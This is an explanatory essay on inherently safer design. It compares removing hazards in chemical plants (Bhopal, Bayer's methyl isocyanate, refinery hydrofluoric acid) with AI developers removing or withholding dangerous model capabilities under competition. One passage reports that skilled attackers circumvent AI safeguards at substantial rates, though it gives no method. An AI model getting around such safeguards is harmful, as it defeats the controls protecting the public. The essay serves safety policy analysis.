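# Forgone capability as the cost of safer AI under competition

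## What inherent safety is, and what giving up a capability costs

In inherently safer design, an engineer removes or reduces a hazard through the choice of material, process or quantity, instead of adding equipment to control it. The approach developed in the chemical industry, where it sometimes makes a plant cheaper as well as safer. AI developers can similarly build a model that lacks a dangerous ability, or build one that has it and add controls. But their customers may be paying for the dangerous ability, which is less often true of the hazards in a chemical plant. A developer that gives up the ability can lose business to competitors that keep it, and it isn't obvious that one company can keep forgoing such abilities alone.

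### Removing a hazard or controlling it

In June 1974 a cloud of flammable vapour exploded at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, and killed 28 people. The main cause was a badly engineered bypass. Murphy and Ackroyd accept this in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, but point out that the plant also held a large stock of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, above its normal boiling point. They say a smaller stock would have made the accident much less severe. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, drew the general lesson in a 1977 lecture titled "What you don't have, can't leak". According to the National Research Council's *The Concepts of Inherently Safer Processes and Assessment* (2012), he questioned why manufacturers stored so much flammable and toxic material at all, and wanted them to try eliminating hazards before turning to systems for managing them.

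One example is methyl isocyanate, the chemical that leaked at Bhopal, India, in 1984. It is a toxic intermediate, meaning a chemical that a factory makes only to turn it into something else, in this case pesticides. Kletz, in *Inherently Safer Plants*, observed that stocks of such materials are convenient but not essential, and that many companies cut theirs drastically after Bhopal. The National Academies describe a plant in Texas that uses up its methyl isocyanate moments after producing it, while the Bayer CropScience site in West Virginia stored large quantities. The Texas plant has very little to leak, and its customers lose nothing because it can still make the product without storing the chemical.

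The alternative is an add-on safeguard, which is a device, filter or procedure that controls a hazard that is still present. Bhopal had several. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Lessons Learned Database* lists outages of the refrigeration, vent gas and flare systems among the root causes, and the emergency water spray could only knock down vapour close to the ground. Kletz makes the same point about fire. A non-flammable material avoids the problems of both water sprays and fire insulation. A water spray works only if someone or something turns it on. Insulation doesn't need to be turned on, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can take it down and forget to put it back.

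This matters most for the worst case. The National Research Council notes that an inherently safer process can put an absolute upper limit on the size of a release, below what a conventional plant could release if all its controls failed at once. The best time to get this benefit is before anyone has built the plant and customers have committed to a product with particular characteristics. Changing an existing plant can cost much more.

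"Inherently safer" is always a comparison. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Definition for Inherently Safer Technology in Production, Transportation, Storage, and Use* (2010) requires anyone using the phrase to name the hazard and the alternative. Suppose a factory can receive a toxic gas in ten one-ton cylinders or in a single ten-ton truck. The cylinders are safer for people living some miles away, because the largest possible leak is smaller. But the truck is safer for the workers, who would otherwise have to connect and disconnect ten cylinders. The same definition says there is no clear boundary between inherent safety and other strategies, and the boundary is no clearer in AI.

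### A model without a capability, and a model with filters

A capability is something an AI model can do, whether or not its developer makes that ability available to users. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes two claims that a developer might have to defend. One is that the system cannot cause serious harm, however anyone modifies or uses it. The other is that the system could cause serious harm, but restrictions prevent it. The second claim also assumes that nobody will steal the system's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or modify the system to get past the restrictions.

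To make the first claim true, a developer can try to keep the capability from forming, which is the equivalent of not keeping the tank. Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn from enormous amounts of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of virology papers, which may make a model better at assisting with potentially harmful biology. A developer can leave such papers out of the training text.

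Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is an example of the other approach. It has the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). When a Fable user sends certain requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system hands them to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which cannot complete the high-risk ones. The fallback is safe because it lacks the capability, but the arrangement depends on the filter, since any request the filter misses goes to the stronger model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes the same design, in which one model has two configurations with different safeguards. Mythos 5.1 goes only to customers in trusted access programs, according to Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. In such programs,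 the developer supplies a restricted capability only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

Skilled attackers can still get past filters and similar safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when given ten attempts. That rate had been falling and covers models released up to July 2025, so it shouldn't be taken as the rate for current systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) still describes safeguards as something skilled people can consistently circumvent, but notes that developers have greatly raised the effort it takes.

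Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is harder to classify. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* counts refusal as a property of the model itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, reports the opposite view, that this training often leaves the underlying capabilities in place. The second view fits the chemical distinction better. If a clever prompt or a little retraining brings the capability back, the hazard was still there, and refusal training belongs with the add-on safeguards. Leaving something out of the training data doesn't guarantee its permanent absence either. The same survey warns that a model with access to online search may pick up what it never learned in training.

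Capability restraint is a developer's decision not to create, not to release or not to fully sell a capability because it is dangerous. Leaving out the virology papers and Anthropic's decision to keep part of what its model can do from most customers are both examples. The second is withholding, which means training a model that has a capability but denying some or all users access to it. The forgone capability is what the developer gives up in either case, including the useful performance and the revenue and market position that go with it.

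### Four costs

People who disagree about whether safety is expensive may be talking about different costs. Four are worth keeping apart.

Developers spend money on safety work, including staff, computing power, data and testing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that safety training and data curation take substantial computing resources and large datasets, while prompting and filters on inputs and outputs need no training. Safety measures can also reduce performance on legitimate tasks. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say that machine unlearning, a family of methods that suppress a model's knowledge of a chosen subject, can make models safer but also prevents some good uses of the same knowledge. Similarly, a biologist with an innocent question loses the stronger model's help whenever a filter sends the question to a weaker one. Researchers often use the term "alignment tax" to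 cover the spending, the lost performance and any delay.

Lost revenue isn't proportional to lost performance. A model can get worse at a task that nobody pays for without losing the developer any sales, while a slight decline at the one task a large customer cares about could lose that customer. Lost market position is the harm that continues after the initial lost sales. A developer that delays a product by a month loses a month of sales. If its customers spend that month building their work around a rival's model, some of them won't return when the product arrives.

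An experiment on filtering shows how much these costs can differ. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether a developer could keep a model from learning one subject without damaging its other abilities. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed medical material from the training data, in some runs by filtering out individual word fragments. Their largest models then did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on tests of biology, other sciences and non-scientific subjects. The classifiers that found the medical text cost a small fraction of what the training cost.

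The experiment measures how cleanly a developer can remove a capability, but not what the capability was worth. By the usual technical standards, the intervention has few drawbacks, since it requires little spending on safety work and does almost no damage outside medicine. But a company that tried to sell the resulting model to hospitals would lose every medical customer it had.

### The argument against lasting restraint

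Whether removal is commercially painful depends largely on whether the capability is dual-use, which means that it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. Finding flaws in software is the standard example. A bank that searches its own code for flaws wants much the same thing from a model as a criminal who searches the bank's code for flaws. With this in hand, the case for thinking that one developer can't hold back for long is fairly simple:

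1. In a chemical plant the hazard is usually a means to the product, so it can go while the product stays.
2. In a general-purpose model, one that handles a wide range of tasks, the dangerous capability is often part of what the developer sells.
3. Removing it therefore costs revenue.
4. Rivals that keep it gain the customers.
5. So restraint by one developer does not last unless something changes its payoff.

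The argument is plausible, but there is room for doubt at every step.

Gasoline is a counterexample to the claim about chemical plants. Dennis Hendershot, a process safety engineer writing in CEP (2012), finds it hard to imagine a way of making gasoline that eliminates the fire hazard, because the property that makes gasoline dangerous also makes it useful. Kletz acknowledged in 1978 that alternatives to hazardous processes would take time and might often prove impossible, and he asked only that designers make a small inventory one of their aims. So chemicals and AI differ only in degree. A model that is good at finding software flaws is more like gasoline than methyl isocyanate. A refiner who can't make gasoline fireproof can still keep less of it on site, which suggests that an AI developer may have partial measures too.

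The overlap between dangerous capabilities and what AI companies sell probably varies by capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* holds that general-purpose models are useful precisely because their knowledge and capabilities are broad, and the 2025 report by Bengio and colleagues cites coding as a highly valuable skill that could also be used for cyberattacks. This supports the argument that useful and dangerous capabilities overlap in software. The argument is much weaker for weapons. The Singapore document by Bengio and colleagues states that no developer benefits from having bioweapon protocols in its training data, and it recommends that companies share filters for such material because they lose so little by doing so. Ordinary laboratory protocols fall somewhere in between, since the same steps can serve benign and harmful experiments.

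Even where customers want the capability, removing it may not reduce revenue much. Bengio, Clare and colleagues say only that limiting capabilities *can* hinder commercial objectives. Much depends on how precisely a developer can remove the capability. Rathi and Radford's result is encouraging, but their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems, and they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects. The effect on revenue also depends on what customers use the system for. The Singapore document notes that people commonly bring chat systems simple questions, summaries and brainstorming, none of which needs the most capable model available. A developer might deny most users a dangerous skill and find that few of them notice, though those few may be the customers who pay the most.

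Rivals gain the customers only if they can do the job and the customers are willing to switch. A developer with a clear lead therefore has some room to restrict its model. According to Axios, Anthropic claimed when it released Fable 5 that the model outscored competing models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on all benchmarks, and a customer who wants the best model for other work might put up with a filter. Such a lead may not last long. The Singapore document puts open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. There is also some reason to think that safety attracts customers, since the same document lists worries about reliability and security among the leading obstacles to adopting AI agents. But demand for reliable products is only weak evidence of demand for restrained ones, because customers can want an agent that doesn't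 delete their files without wanting one that can't find software flaws.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises, because they don't show that restraint always leaves a developer worse off. Restraint has benefits, including a smaller chance of a disaster that the developer would have to answer for, and these could exceed the four costs combined. "Does not last" is also vague, since a company with enough money or conviction might bear a loss for years. Anthropic's two-tier release shows that a developer can withhold part of a model's capability and keep selling the rest, but the first such release dates only from June 2026 and came from a company that claimed to be ahead.

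Still, the worry behind the argument is reasonable. The Singapore document finds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability to make developers use them. It adds that coalitions usually handle AI risks better than individual companies or countries. A developer's payoff could change if it owned the product that replaces the dangerous one, or sold the restricted capability to verified customers. It could also change if a law bound its rivals as well, or if the rivals agreed to hold back too.

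## When the inherently safer chemical plant is also the cheaper one

The argument against lasting restraint began with the claim that a chemical company can usually remove a hazard and go on selling the same product. If the plant without the hazard is also cheaper, the company gives up nothing, and self-interest alone should lead it to build that plant. Trevor Kletz called a 1984 book *Cheaper, Safer Plants*, and in 2003 he was still claiming that inherently safer designs usually cost less. His reasoning is good, but surprisingly little evidence supports it.

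### Where the savings come from

A plant that holds less hazardous material needs smaller vessels, which cost less and take up less land. *Are We Too Risk-Averse for Inherent Safety?* (Edwards, 2004) gives the example of distillation towers. Engineers often fit these with trays that hold liquid, but a tower filled with packing is usually smaller and cheaper and holds less liquid that could leak.

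The company also needs fewer protective systems, such as alarms, relief valves and sprinklers, which it would have to buy and then test and repair for as long as the plant runs. Industry insiders cited by Edwards put safety, health and environmental (SHE) equipment at 10 to 50% of the capital cost of a conventional plant. They say companies overlook the possible saving because they assume any plant will need this equipment. *How to Integrate Inherent SHE in Process Development and Plant Design*, by Mansfield, Turney and colleagues, reports that some companies were working hard to cut out valves, gaskets and sampling points, which are the most likely places for a leak and also cost money to install and maintain.

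A simpler plant needs less supervision and sometimes wastes less raw material, which is usually the largest operating cost. A continuous reactor, through which material flows steadily, holds far less material at any moment than a large stirred tank. If it also mixes better and removes heat faster, the yield often rises. Edwards says that inherent safety has no direct bearing on productivity, so the saving in raw material depends on the equipment chosen.

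Insurance should cost less too, since insurers would have less to pay out. Compliance may also get cheaper, because many safety rules apply only above a threshold quantity of a dangerous substance. But this gives a company little reason to cut its stock unless that stock is close to the threshold.

Some savings take years to appear. AIChE's *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* (2023) gives the example of replacing painted carbon-steel pipe with stainless steel. The stainless pipe costs more to install but doesn't need painting and corrodes much less, so it may well be cheaper over its service life. Lifecycle cost, which covers a plant from design to closure, is therefore a fairer basis for comparison than construction cost.

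### A worked example

Suppose a company is choosing between two new plants that would make the same product in the same quantity for 20 years. The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars, and undiscounted, so a dollar spent in year 20 counts as much as a dollar spent today.

| Cost over 20 years | Conventional plant | Inherently safer plant |
|---|---|---|
| Basic plant | 100 | 105 |
| Protective equipment | 15 | 4 |
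| Upkeep | 60 (3 a year) | 20 (1 a year) |
| Total | 175 | 129 |

The safer plant saves 46 in total. Its basic equipment costs 5 more, but the company spends 11 less on protection, so the plant costs 6 less by opening day. Lower upkeep saves the other 40. Discounting would shrink the upkeep saving, but the safer plant would still be cheaper. Before discounting, its basic equipment would have to cost another 46 for the two plants to cost the same.

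The example assumes that the safer plant needs so little protection and upkeep, and it leaves out accidents. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) describes a way to include them. If an accident would cost a company $50 million and has a 3% chance of happening each year, its expected cost is $1.5 million a year. A measure that halves the chance is then worth up to $750,000 a year to the company.

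Engineers can badly underestimate the chance that all of a plant's protective layers will fail. Three layers that each fail one time in 10,000 give a combined risk of one in a trillion, but only if the failures are independent, which they weren't at Bhopal. One careless manager or underfunded maintenance department can weaken all three layers at once. The National Research Council points out that such underestimates make inherent safety look less worthwhile than it is, and thinks companies may be choosing conventional protection where an inherently safer process would have done much better at reasonable cost.

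### What the evidence consists of

Edwards, an advocate of inherent safety, thought that safer plants should intuitively be cheaper, but he conceded in 2004 that plant data had not confirmed this. He knew of no company that had published numbers showing it had saved money or time this way.

Edwards had studied the question himself. In 1993 he and Lawrence published a paper whose title asked whether there is a relation between plant costs and inherent safety. They compared several routes, or sequences of reactions, for making methyl methacrylate, a raw material for acrylic plastics. They also developed one of the first indexes for scoring a route's inherent safety. Comparing routes to the same product is sensible because differences in cost can't then be due to differences in what the plants sell. But the costs are estimates for possible plants, and Edwards's concession eleven years later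 shows that he did not think the question was settled.

The European INSIDE project was meant to supply harder evidence. It began in 1994 with money from the European Commission, and its staff first interviewed more than 20 companies. According to Mansfield and colleagues, several companies thought inherent safety could reduce lifecycle costs, while several doubted that it was cost-effective and wanted to see good case studies. These were predictions, mostly from people with little experience of the approach. The final phase was supposed to test it on real industrial projects, and CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists cost among the benefits the trials were to demonstrate. The project produced a toolkit for finding and comparing safer options. Edwards discussed the toolkit in 2004 but still knew of no published savings, so if the trials measured any, the figures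 had not reached Edwards, who was looking for them.

The most impressive numbers are anecdotal. Edwards repeats a specialist company's claim that a continuous reactor makes three times as much product as a stirred tank holding 65,000 times as much material. The entire continuous plant supposedly costs less than half as much as the tank alone. Insiders reported 10% cuts in maintenance, 20% cuts in downtime, and projects that typically paid for themselves in under two years. These claims could be true, but they come from people selling equipment or recounting their experience, and nobody can check them against a plant's accounts.

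Later researchers have worked more on methods of calculation. Khan and Amyotte published an inherent safety index in 2004 and added a cost model in 2005, so that a designer could assess safety and cost together. The estimates from such a tool are only as good as the costs the designer enters. The National Research Council found in 2012 that industry had generally not adopted such indexes, partly because the weights they use to combine different hazards are hard to justify. The 2023 article from AIChE, by four authors from the consultancy AcuTech, states that inherent safety has been shown to reduce manufacturing costs. It gives many practical examples from existing plants but does not report any plant's costs before and after a change.

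### Whether the successes are typical

Even if every published example showed a saving, the examples would be weak evidence about the typical case. Mansfield and Cassidy, reporting on a pilot study for Britain's safety regulator in *Inherently Safer Approaches to Plant Design*, found that designers rarely applied inherent safety deliberately, and concluded that the known examples had probably arisen from other pressures, such as economics or a poor safety record. The literature gains an example when a company picks a process because it is cheap and later notices that it is also safer, but usually not when a company rejects a safer process because it is expensive. Examples collected this way would show savings even if most safer designs cost more.

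There are also fewer distinct cases than the number of publications suggests. The INSIDE reviewers went through more than 100 references and found that many repeated the same points and examples, often adding little to Kletz's early publications.

Some real savings probably go unpublished, which biases the record in the other direction. Companies treat their costs as confidential, and Edwards suggests they have another reason to keep quiet, because publicizing one inherently safer plant draws attention to their other plants, which they may then face pressure to rebuild. But there's no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. The evidence supports the claim that safer plants are sometimes cheaper. There are good engineering reasons to think they are *usually* cheaper, but that is still a plausible guess.

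### Methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia

The best-documented case is a pesticide plant that had several owners, the last of them Bayer CropScience. From 1961 to 1977 the plant made carbaryl, an insecticide, without using methyl isocyanate. In 1978 the owner switched to a process that used it. The two processes start from the same ingredients but combine them in a different order. Edwards mentions that if Bhopal had used the older order, there would have been no methyl isocyanate there to escape.

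The owner had reasons to switch to the process with methyl isocyanate. According to the National Research Council, the old process was highly corrosive, wasted more material and caused more pollution, which new environmental laws were making harder to tolerate. An internal report put the yield at 86% before the change and 92% after it. This is one of the few before-and-after comparisons in the discussion. The old process used phosgene, which is also very toxic.

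Later owners looked for ways to store less methyl isocyanate. Between 1989 and 1991, Rhône-Poulenc considered giving each of the four pesticide lines its own small unit for the chemical. Each line would have held less of it, but an accident could have happened in four times as many places, and the company decided that the complications outweighed the benefit.

In 2010 Bayer compared its existing process, which kept a large stock of methyl isocyanate, with four others. The committee published Bayer's cost figures only as "high" or "low", to protect confidential information. Three of the alternatives had high operating costs. The fourth was DuPont's process, which lets the Texas plant use methyl isocyanate as soon as it forms, without storing it. Its operating cost was low, like that of the existing process.

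The DuPont process was worse in almost every other respect. Bayer would have had to install new equipment, pay a licence fee and learn to run an unfamiliar process. It also produced less pure methyl isocyanate, particularly at startup, and aldicarb, another of the plant's pesticides, needed a very pure supply. Impurities could make the finished granules clump in farmers' equipment or give off more toxic dust. Purifying the chemical first would have meant storing some of it, which would have undone part of the safety gain.

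Changing the process would probably also have required a new approval from the Environmental Protection Agency. That could take months or years, and farmers who had to find another pesticide for a season might not come back. In this respect, Bayer's position was more like an AI developer's than a simple contrast between chemicals and AI suggests, because removing the hazard could have affected the quality of its products and driven customers away. The pesticides were also near the end of their commercial life, which left little time to recover any investment.

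Bayer kept the existing process and announced that it would cut the maximum stock from 200,000 pounds to 40,000, as part of a $25 million project that also added protective layers. The committee found no specific analysis behind the 40,000-pound figure. A smaller stock isn't always safer, because operators then have to stop and restart production more often, which is when accidents are most likely.

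The plant never resumed making methyl isocyanate. Local residents sued in February 2011, and in March Bayer abandoned the restart, blaming uncertainty over delays. The committee noted that Bayer's comparison of processes had left out the volume of chemical stored, the risk of a release into the community and the likelihood of a lawsuit. The comparison therefore omitted a legal risk that helped to end production. The case shows that a hazardous process can be expensive even without a leak, but it doesn't prove that DuPont's process would have been the better investment, since Bayer already planned to phase out methyl isocyanate within a few years.

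Nobody worked out the full lifecycle costs. ISHN's *CSB seeks comment on National Academy of Sciences study* reports that Congress had appropriated $600,000 for the study and specifically asked for the cost of alternatives to be examined. But the National Research Council committee concluded that it lacked the time and resources for a full analysis of manufacturing and energy costs.

### Why companies adopt the approach slowly

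If safer plants are often cheaper, companies that don't build them seem to be passing up savings. They may not know about the approach; lack of awareness was the largest single hurdle in the INSIDE interviews, at 30%. By 2002 this explanation was less convincing. Gupta and Edwards surveyed 63 practitioners in 11 countries, all of whom had heard of inherent safety. Of the 39 reasons respondents gave for not using it, 25 were doubts about the benefits or a preference for traditional methods. The sample included 15 known enthusiasts, so the profession was probably less well informed and less keen than the survey suggests.

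Part of the problem is that, early in a project, estimators work out maintenance, insurance and supporting equipment as fixed percentages of the cost of the main plant, using ratios from existing plants. In the worked example, protection for the conventional plant costs 15% of the basic plant and a year's upkeep costs 3%. An estimator who used the same ratios for the safer plant would add about 16 for protection and 63 for upkeep to the basic plant's 105, for a total of roughly 184. The safer plant would then look 9 more expensive than the conventional one, when it would really cost 129. An estimator could adjust the ratios, but would take the blame if the adjustment was wrong.

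Safety specialists also tend to arrive too late. Mansfield and Cassidy note that up to 80% of a plant's cost can be settled by the time designers have drawn the conceptual flowsheet, the first outline of the process. Chemists make many decisions before then, and they mainly want a reaction that works. Edwards cites a letter from Stanley Grossel, a process designer since 1950, who had often told his managers that a process was hazardous and should be changed. They replied that they had already spent too much time and money, and told him to add whatever safety equipment he needed.

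Even a profitable change can fail a company's financial test. Edwards reports that companies wanted capital spending to pay for itself within a year. Insiders said inherently safer projects typically had a payback time of under two years, which is a very good return but may still miss that target. The person proposing the change also has little to gain. One survey respondent explained that if it succeeds, "the management will take the credit, otherwise my neck will be on the block."

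Regulators did little to change this. Official guidance in Britain and the European Union often recommended inherent safety, but Edwards found no enforcement of it. Some older rules removed part of the saving by requiring a relief valve even on vessels strong enough to withstand the highest foreseeable pressure. The company then had to buy and maintain a valve it didn't need, and the valve could leak.

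Competition makes delay expensive for makers of specialised chemicals, who earn most of their profit before rivals catch up and so care more about getting to market than about reducing production costs. Drug companies have a similar problem, because regulatory approval fixes the manufacturing process along with the drug, and the equipment used for the first trial batches tends to determine the design of the full-scale plant. Edwards describes a contract manufacturer that lost its chlorine supply facility in a fire, with a major release of the gas. Generating chlorine on site as needed would have been inherently safer, but switching to it would have taken longer than rebuilding. The company was afraid of losing its customers, so it put back the large tank of liquid chlorine.

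## Why refineries kept hydrofluoric acid

About 40 American oil refineries make a component of gasoline with hydrofluoric acid (HF), which can drift for miles as a poisonous cloud if it escapes. Other refineries make the same component with sulfuric acid, which is far less likely to become airborne. Drivers can't tell which acid a refinery used, so refiners don't have the trouble with product quality that Bayer expected with its pesticides. Even so, very few refiners have switched from HF in the decades they have had to do it.

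### What the acid does

A refinery makes much of its gasoline by cracking heavy oil into smaller molecules, some of which come out too small for gasoline. An alkylation unit joins these leftovers into a heavier liquid called alkylate. RBN Energy, an energy consultancy, puts alkylate at about 15% of American gasoline. Refiners value alkylate because it has a high octane rating, evaporates slowly and contains little sulfur, which helps them meet clean-fuel rules.

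The acid is a catalyst, so it makes the reaction happen without ending up in the product. *The substitution of hydrofluoric acid with sulfuric acid in the alkylation unit* (Hung and Agrawal, 2021), a student report for a process safety course at Purdue University, compares what happens when each acid escapes. HF boils at 67°F, about room temperature, and its vapour stays close to the ground. In a 1986 test in the Nevada desert, lethal concentrations reached five miles from the release. Sulfuric acid boils at 626°F. In a 1991 test, Quest Consultants released sulfuric acid under conditions that favoured an airborne mist, and no mist formed. Sulfuric acid can still cause terrible burns, but generally only to people close to it.

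Refiners rely on water sprays to knock down escaping HF. Hung and Agrawal say the sprays catch about 90% of it in practice. In 2009 a fire at Citgo's refinery in Corpus Christi, Texas, released about 42,000 pounds of HF. About 4,000 pounds got past the water, and the wind carried it towards the ship channel. In Texas City, by contrast, more than 1,000 people sought treatment after a release in 1987, and hospitals admitted 95, according to a lawsuit described in Random Lengths News' *Hydrogen Fluoride Refinery Suit Gets A Second Chance In Federal Court* (2026).

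Two refineries near Los Angeles use modified hydrofluoric acid, which contains an additive meant to keep it from forming a mist. In Truthout's *US Refineries Persist in Using Toxic Acid, Despite Safer Alternatives*, Ron White of the Union of Concerned Scientists says the additive may shrink a release but doesn't make the acid less toxic. An official of the United Steelworkers, which represents many refinery workers, says there has been little research to settle the matter.

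### The alternatives

Sulfuric acid is the obvious replacement, since refiners have used it for more than 75 years and it already produces about half of American alkylate. It is less dangerous than HF, but refiners need much more of it. *Critical Considerations and Factors for US Refiners to Address* (2022), which the engineering consultancy Becht wrote for the refiners' trade group AFPM, estimates that a sulfuric acid unit uses about 200 times as much acid. An HF unit cleans its own acid for reuse, while most American refiners send spent sulfuric acid to another plant. Becht expects about 500 truckloads a month. Hung and Agrawal put the number at 20 to 30 trucks a day for a fairly large unit, or 600 to 900 a month, compared with two to four a month for HF.

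Solid catalysts avoid this trade-off because a solid can't leak or form a cloud, but carbon deposits build up on the surface and stop the reaction. *Revamp of HF alkylation unit employs solid-acid catalyst* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2009), by engineers from the catalyst developer Exelus and a Nigerian refinery, describes a unit with two reactors. One makes alkylate while a hot mixture of hydrogen and hydrocarbons cleans the catalyst in the other. In 2022, Becht knew of only two solid-catalyst units, both in China.

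Ionic liquids, which are salts that stay liquid at low temperatures, were only slightly further along. Becht counted fewer than ten units worldwide, including the one at Chevron's Salt Lake City refinery, and did not consider either technology proven enough to recommend. That judgment may be becoming outdated. In November 2026, Steve Goldsmith of the Torrance Refinery Action Alliance, a residents' group that campaigns against HF, told Random Lengths News that two American refineries and four in Turkey had recently switched to a much safer alternative.

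### What conversion would cost

Becht estimates that replacing a hydrofluoric acid (HF) unit with a new sulfuric acid unit would cost $200 million to $850 million per refinery. *The Case for Continued Use of HF Alkylation in Refining* (Green, 2023), written for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main lobby, cites $12 billion to $19 billion for all the American units. Both organisations represent companies that would have to pay for the replacements, so they have a reason to prefer high figures.

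Hung and Agrawal give a much lower figure of $120 million for a unit that makes 25,000 barrels a day. The figure comes from a 2016 study that southern California's air quality regulator commissioned from Norton Engineering while looking into alternatives to HF. Elessent, which sells conversions to sulfuric acid and so has the opposite interest from the refiners, claims that reusing equipment cuts the cost to 40 to 60% of that of a new unit.

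The estimates are easier to compare per barrel of daily capacity. Becht puts total US HF capacity at 500,000 barrels a day.

| Estimate | What it covers | Total | Per barrel of daily capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becht | Sulfuric acid units at all 41 refineries | $15–41 billion | $30,000–82,000 |
| Green | Replacing all US units | $12–19 billion | $24,000–38,000 |
| Norton Engineering | Converting one 25,000-barrel unit | $120 million | $4,800 |
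| Exelus | Fitting a solid catalyst to one 3,000-barrel unit | Under $9 million | Under $3,000 |

Becht's national total is the easiest to revise downward. Becht presents it as the cost of the new units alone, but 41 units at $200 million to $850 million each would cost about $8 billion to $35 billion. The published total matches 41 times Becht's all-inclusive figure, which adds demolition, an acid regeneration plant and a safety study. The top of the range also assumes that every refinery has the most expensive unit. Green's total averages $290 million to $460 million per refinery, which is within Becht's range for a single unit.

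Norton's figure is harder to reconcile with these. Part of the gap arises because converting a unit costs less than building a new one. If Elessent is right about the savings, a $120 million conversion corresponds to a new unit costing $200 million to $300 million, or up to $12,000 per barrel. Even the top of that range is half of Green's lower figure. Large units usually cost less per barrel and construction prices have risen since 2016, so generous assumptions might explain most of the remaining gap. Exelus's figure is for a different technology and comes from a paper study of a very small unit. Getting rid of HF could plausibly cost an average-sized refinery anywhere from under $100 million to over $400 million.

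Even the middle of that range is high compared with what these refineries are worth. The refining company PBF bought the whole Torrance refinery, near Los Angeles, for $538 million in 2016, while one industry estimate put a new sulfuric acid unit there at about $600 million. RBN Energy cites an analysis estimating that replacement would cost at least 70% of the refinery's value at more than half of the sites. Critics think the industry has inflated these numbers, and Norton's study gives the critics some support.

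### A plant that already exists

The worked example in the previous section compared two unbuilt plants. Suppose instead that the company already owns the conventional one. It has spent $115 million on the basic plant and its protective equipment, and it can't get that money back. This is a sunk cost, so it should play no part in the company's next decision.

Running the old plant for another 20 years costs 60 in upkeep. Replacing it costs 129, with 109 to build the safer plant and 20 to maintain it. The safer plant is therefore 69 more expensive, although it was 46 cheaper before the company had built either one. This changed because the company has already spent 115 on the old plant. Discounting widens the gap, since the company pays for construction now and saves on upkeep later.

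If reusing equipment brings the cost of conversion down to 40 to 60% of the 109, the total over 20 years falls to between 64 and 85. The low end is only 4 more than keeping the old plant, and a modest cut in insurance or expected accident costs would cover the difference. But the example leaves out demolition, which Becht puts at about $30 million for an average HF unit, and lost sales while the unit is down. Elessent says the final work can fit into a shutdown of 30 to 45 days if there is room to build the new equipment alongside the old. Becht says a refinery that has to build on the same spot could be without alkylation for about three years.

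The cheapest time to switch is therefore when the old unit has worn out and the company has to replace it anyway. Refiners can put off replacement for a very long time. A pipe that ruptured at a Philadelphia refinery in 2019 was almost 50 years old.

### Torrance, Superior and Philadelphia

On 18 February 2015, an explosion at the Torrance refinery, then owned by ExxonMobil, injured four workers and sent 14 schools into lockdown (Los Angeles Times, *Torrance residents call for the ban of ‘flesh-eating’ chemical used at refinery*, 2026). A 40-ton piece of debris landed within five feet of a tank of hydrofluoric acid. No acid cloud formed, but residents founded the Torrance Refinery Action Alliance, and the regional air regulator began work on a rule that might have phased out the acid.

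In April 2018, a fire at Husky Energy's refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, forced people nearby to evacuate. Truthout's early account said 17 people went to hospital. A tank containing about 15,000 pounds of HF was at risk but stayed intact. Hung and Agrawal describe the main federal response to Torrance and Superior, a 2019 letter from the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, asking the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to update its 1993 study of HF.

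HF did escape in Philadelphia that June. CSB (2022) traced the accident to a corroded pipe elbow in the alkylation unit. The explosions threw a 38,000-pound fragment across the Schuylkill River. The unit released 5,239 pounds of HF, but no injuries were linked to the release (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Philadelphia refinery fire report languishes in federal safety agency depleted by Trump*, 2021). The CSB recommended that the EPA require refineries with HF units to study safer technology, and the EPA adopted that requirement in 2024.

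Property damage at Philadelphia came to about $750 million, according to National Law Review's *CSB Recommends EPA Initiate Prioritization under TSCA*. Using sulfuric acid would not necessarily have prevented this loss, because alkylation units contain flammable hydrocarbons whichever acid they use, and these can destroy a refinery on their own. The distinctive danger of HF is to people downwind, and when they narrowly escape harm, the company pays nothing for having endangered them. An owner who compares the price of conversion with past losses will therefore see a weaker case for converting than the neighbours would.

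### The dispute over keeping it

The industry first points to its safety record. Refiners follow an API standard for HF units that calls for leak detectors, remotely operated valves and systems to move the acid quickly away from a leak. Green quotes an API official who counts only four HF incidents from 2016 to 2020, none of which injured the public or led to an evacuation. This count presumably excludes the Superior evacuation because the tank there didn't leak. The United Steelworkers counted 131 incidents, including near misses, over a few earlier years.

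Five years without a disaster is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Suppose each of 41 refineries had a one in 1,000 chance per year of releasing a deadly cloud over a town. The country would average one such disaster about every 24 years, but the chance of seeing none in any five-year period would still be about 80%. Debris landing five feet from a tank suggests that the record was partly due to luck, though the near misses don't prove that the risk is this high.

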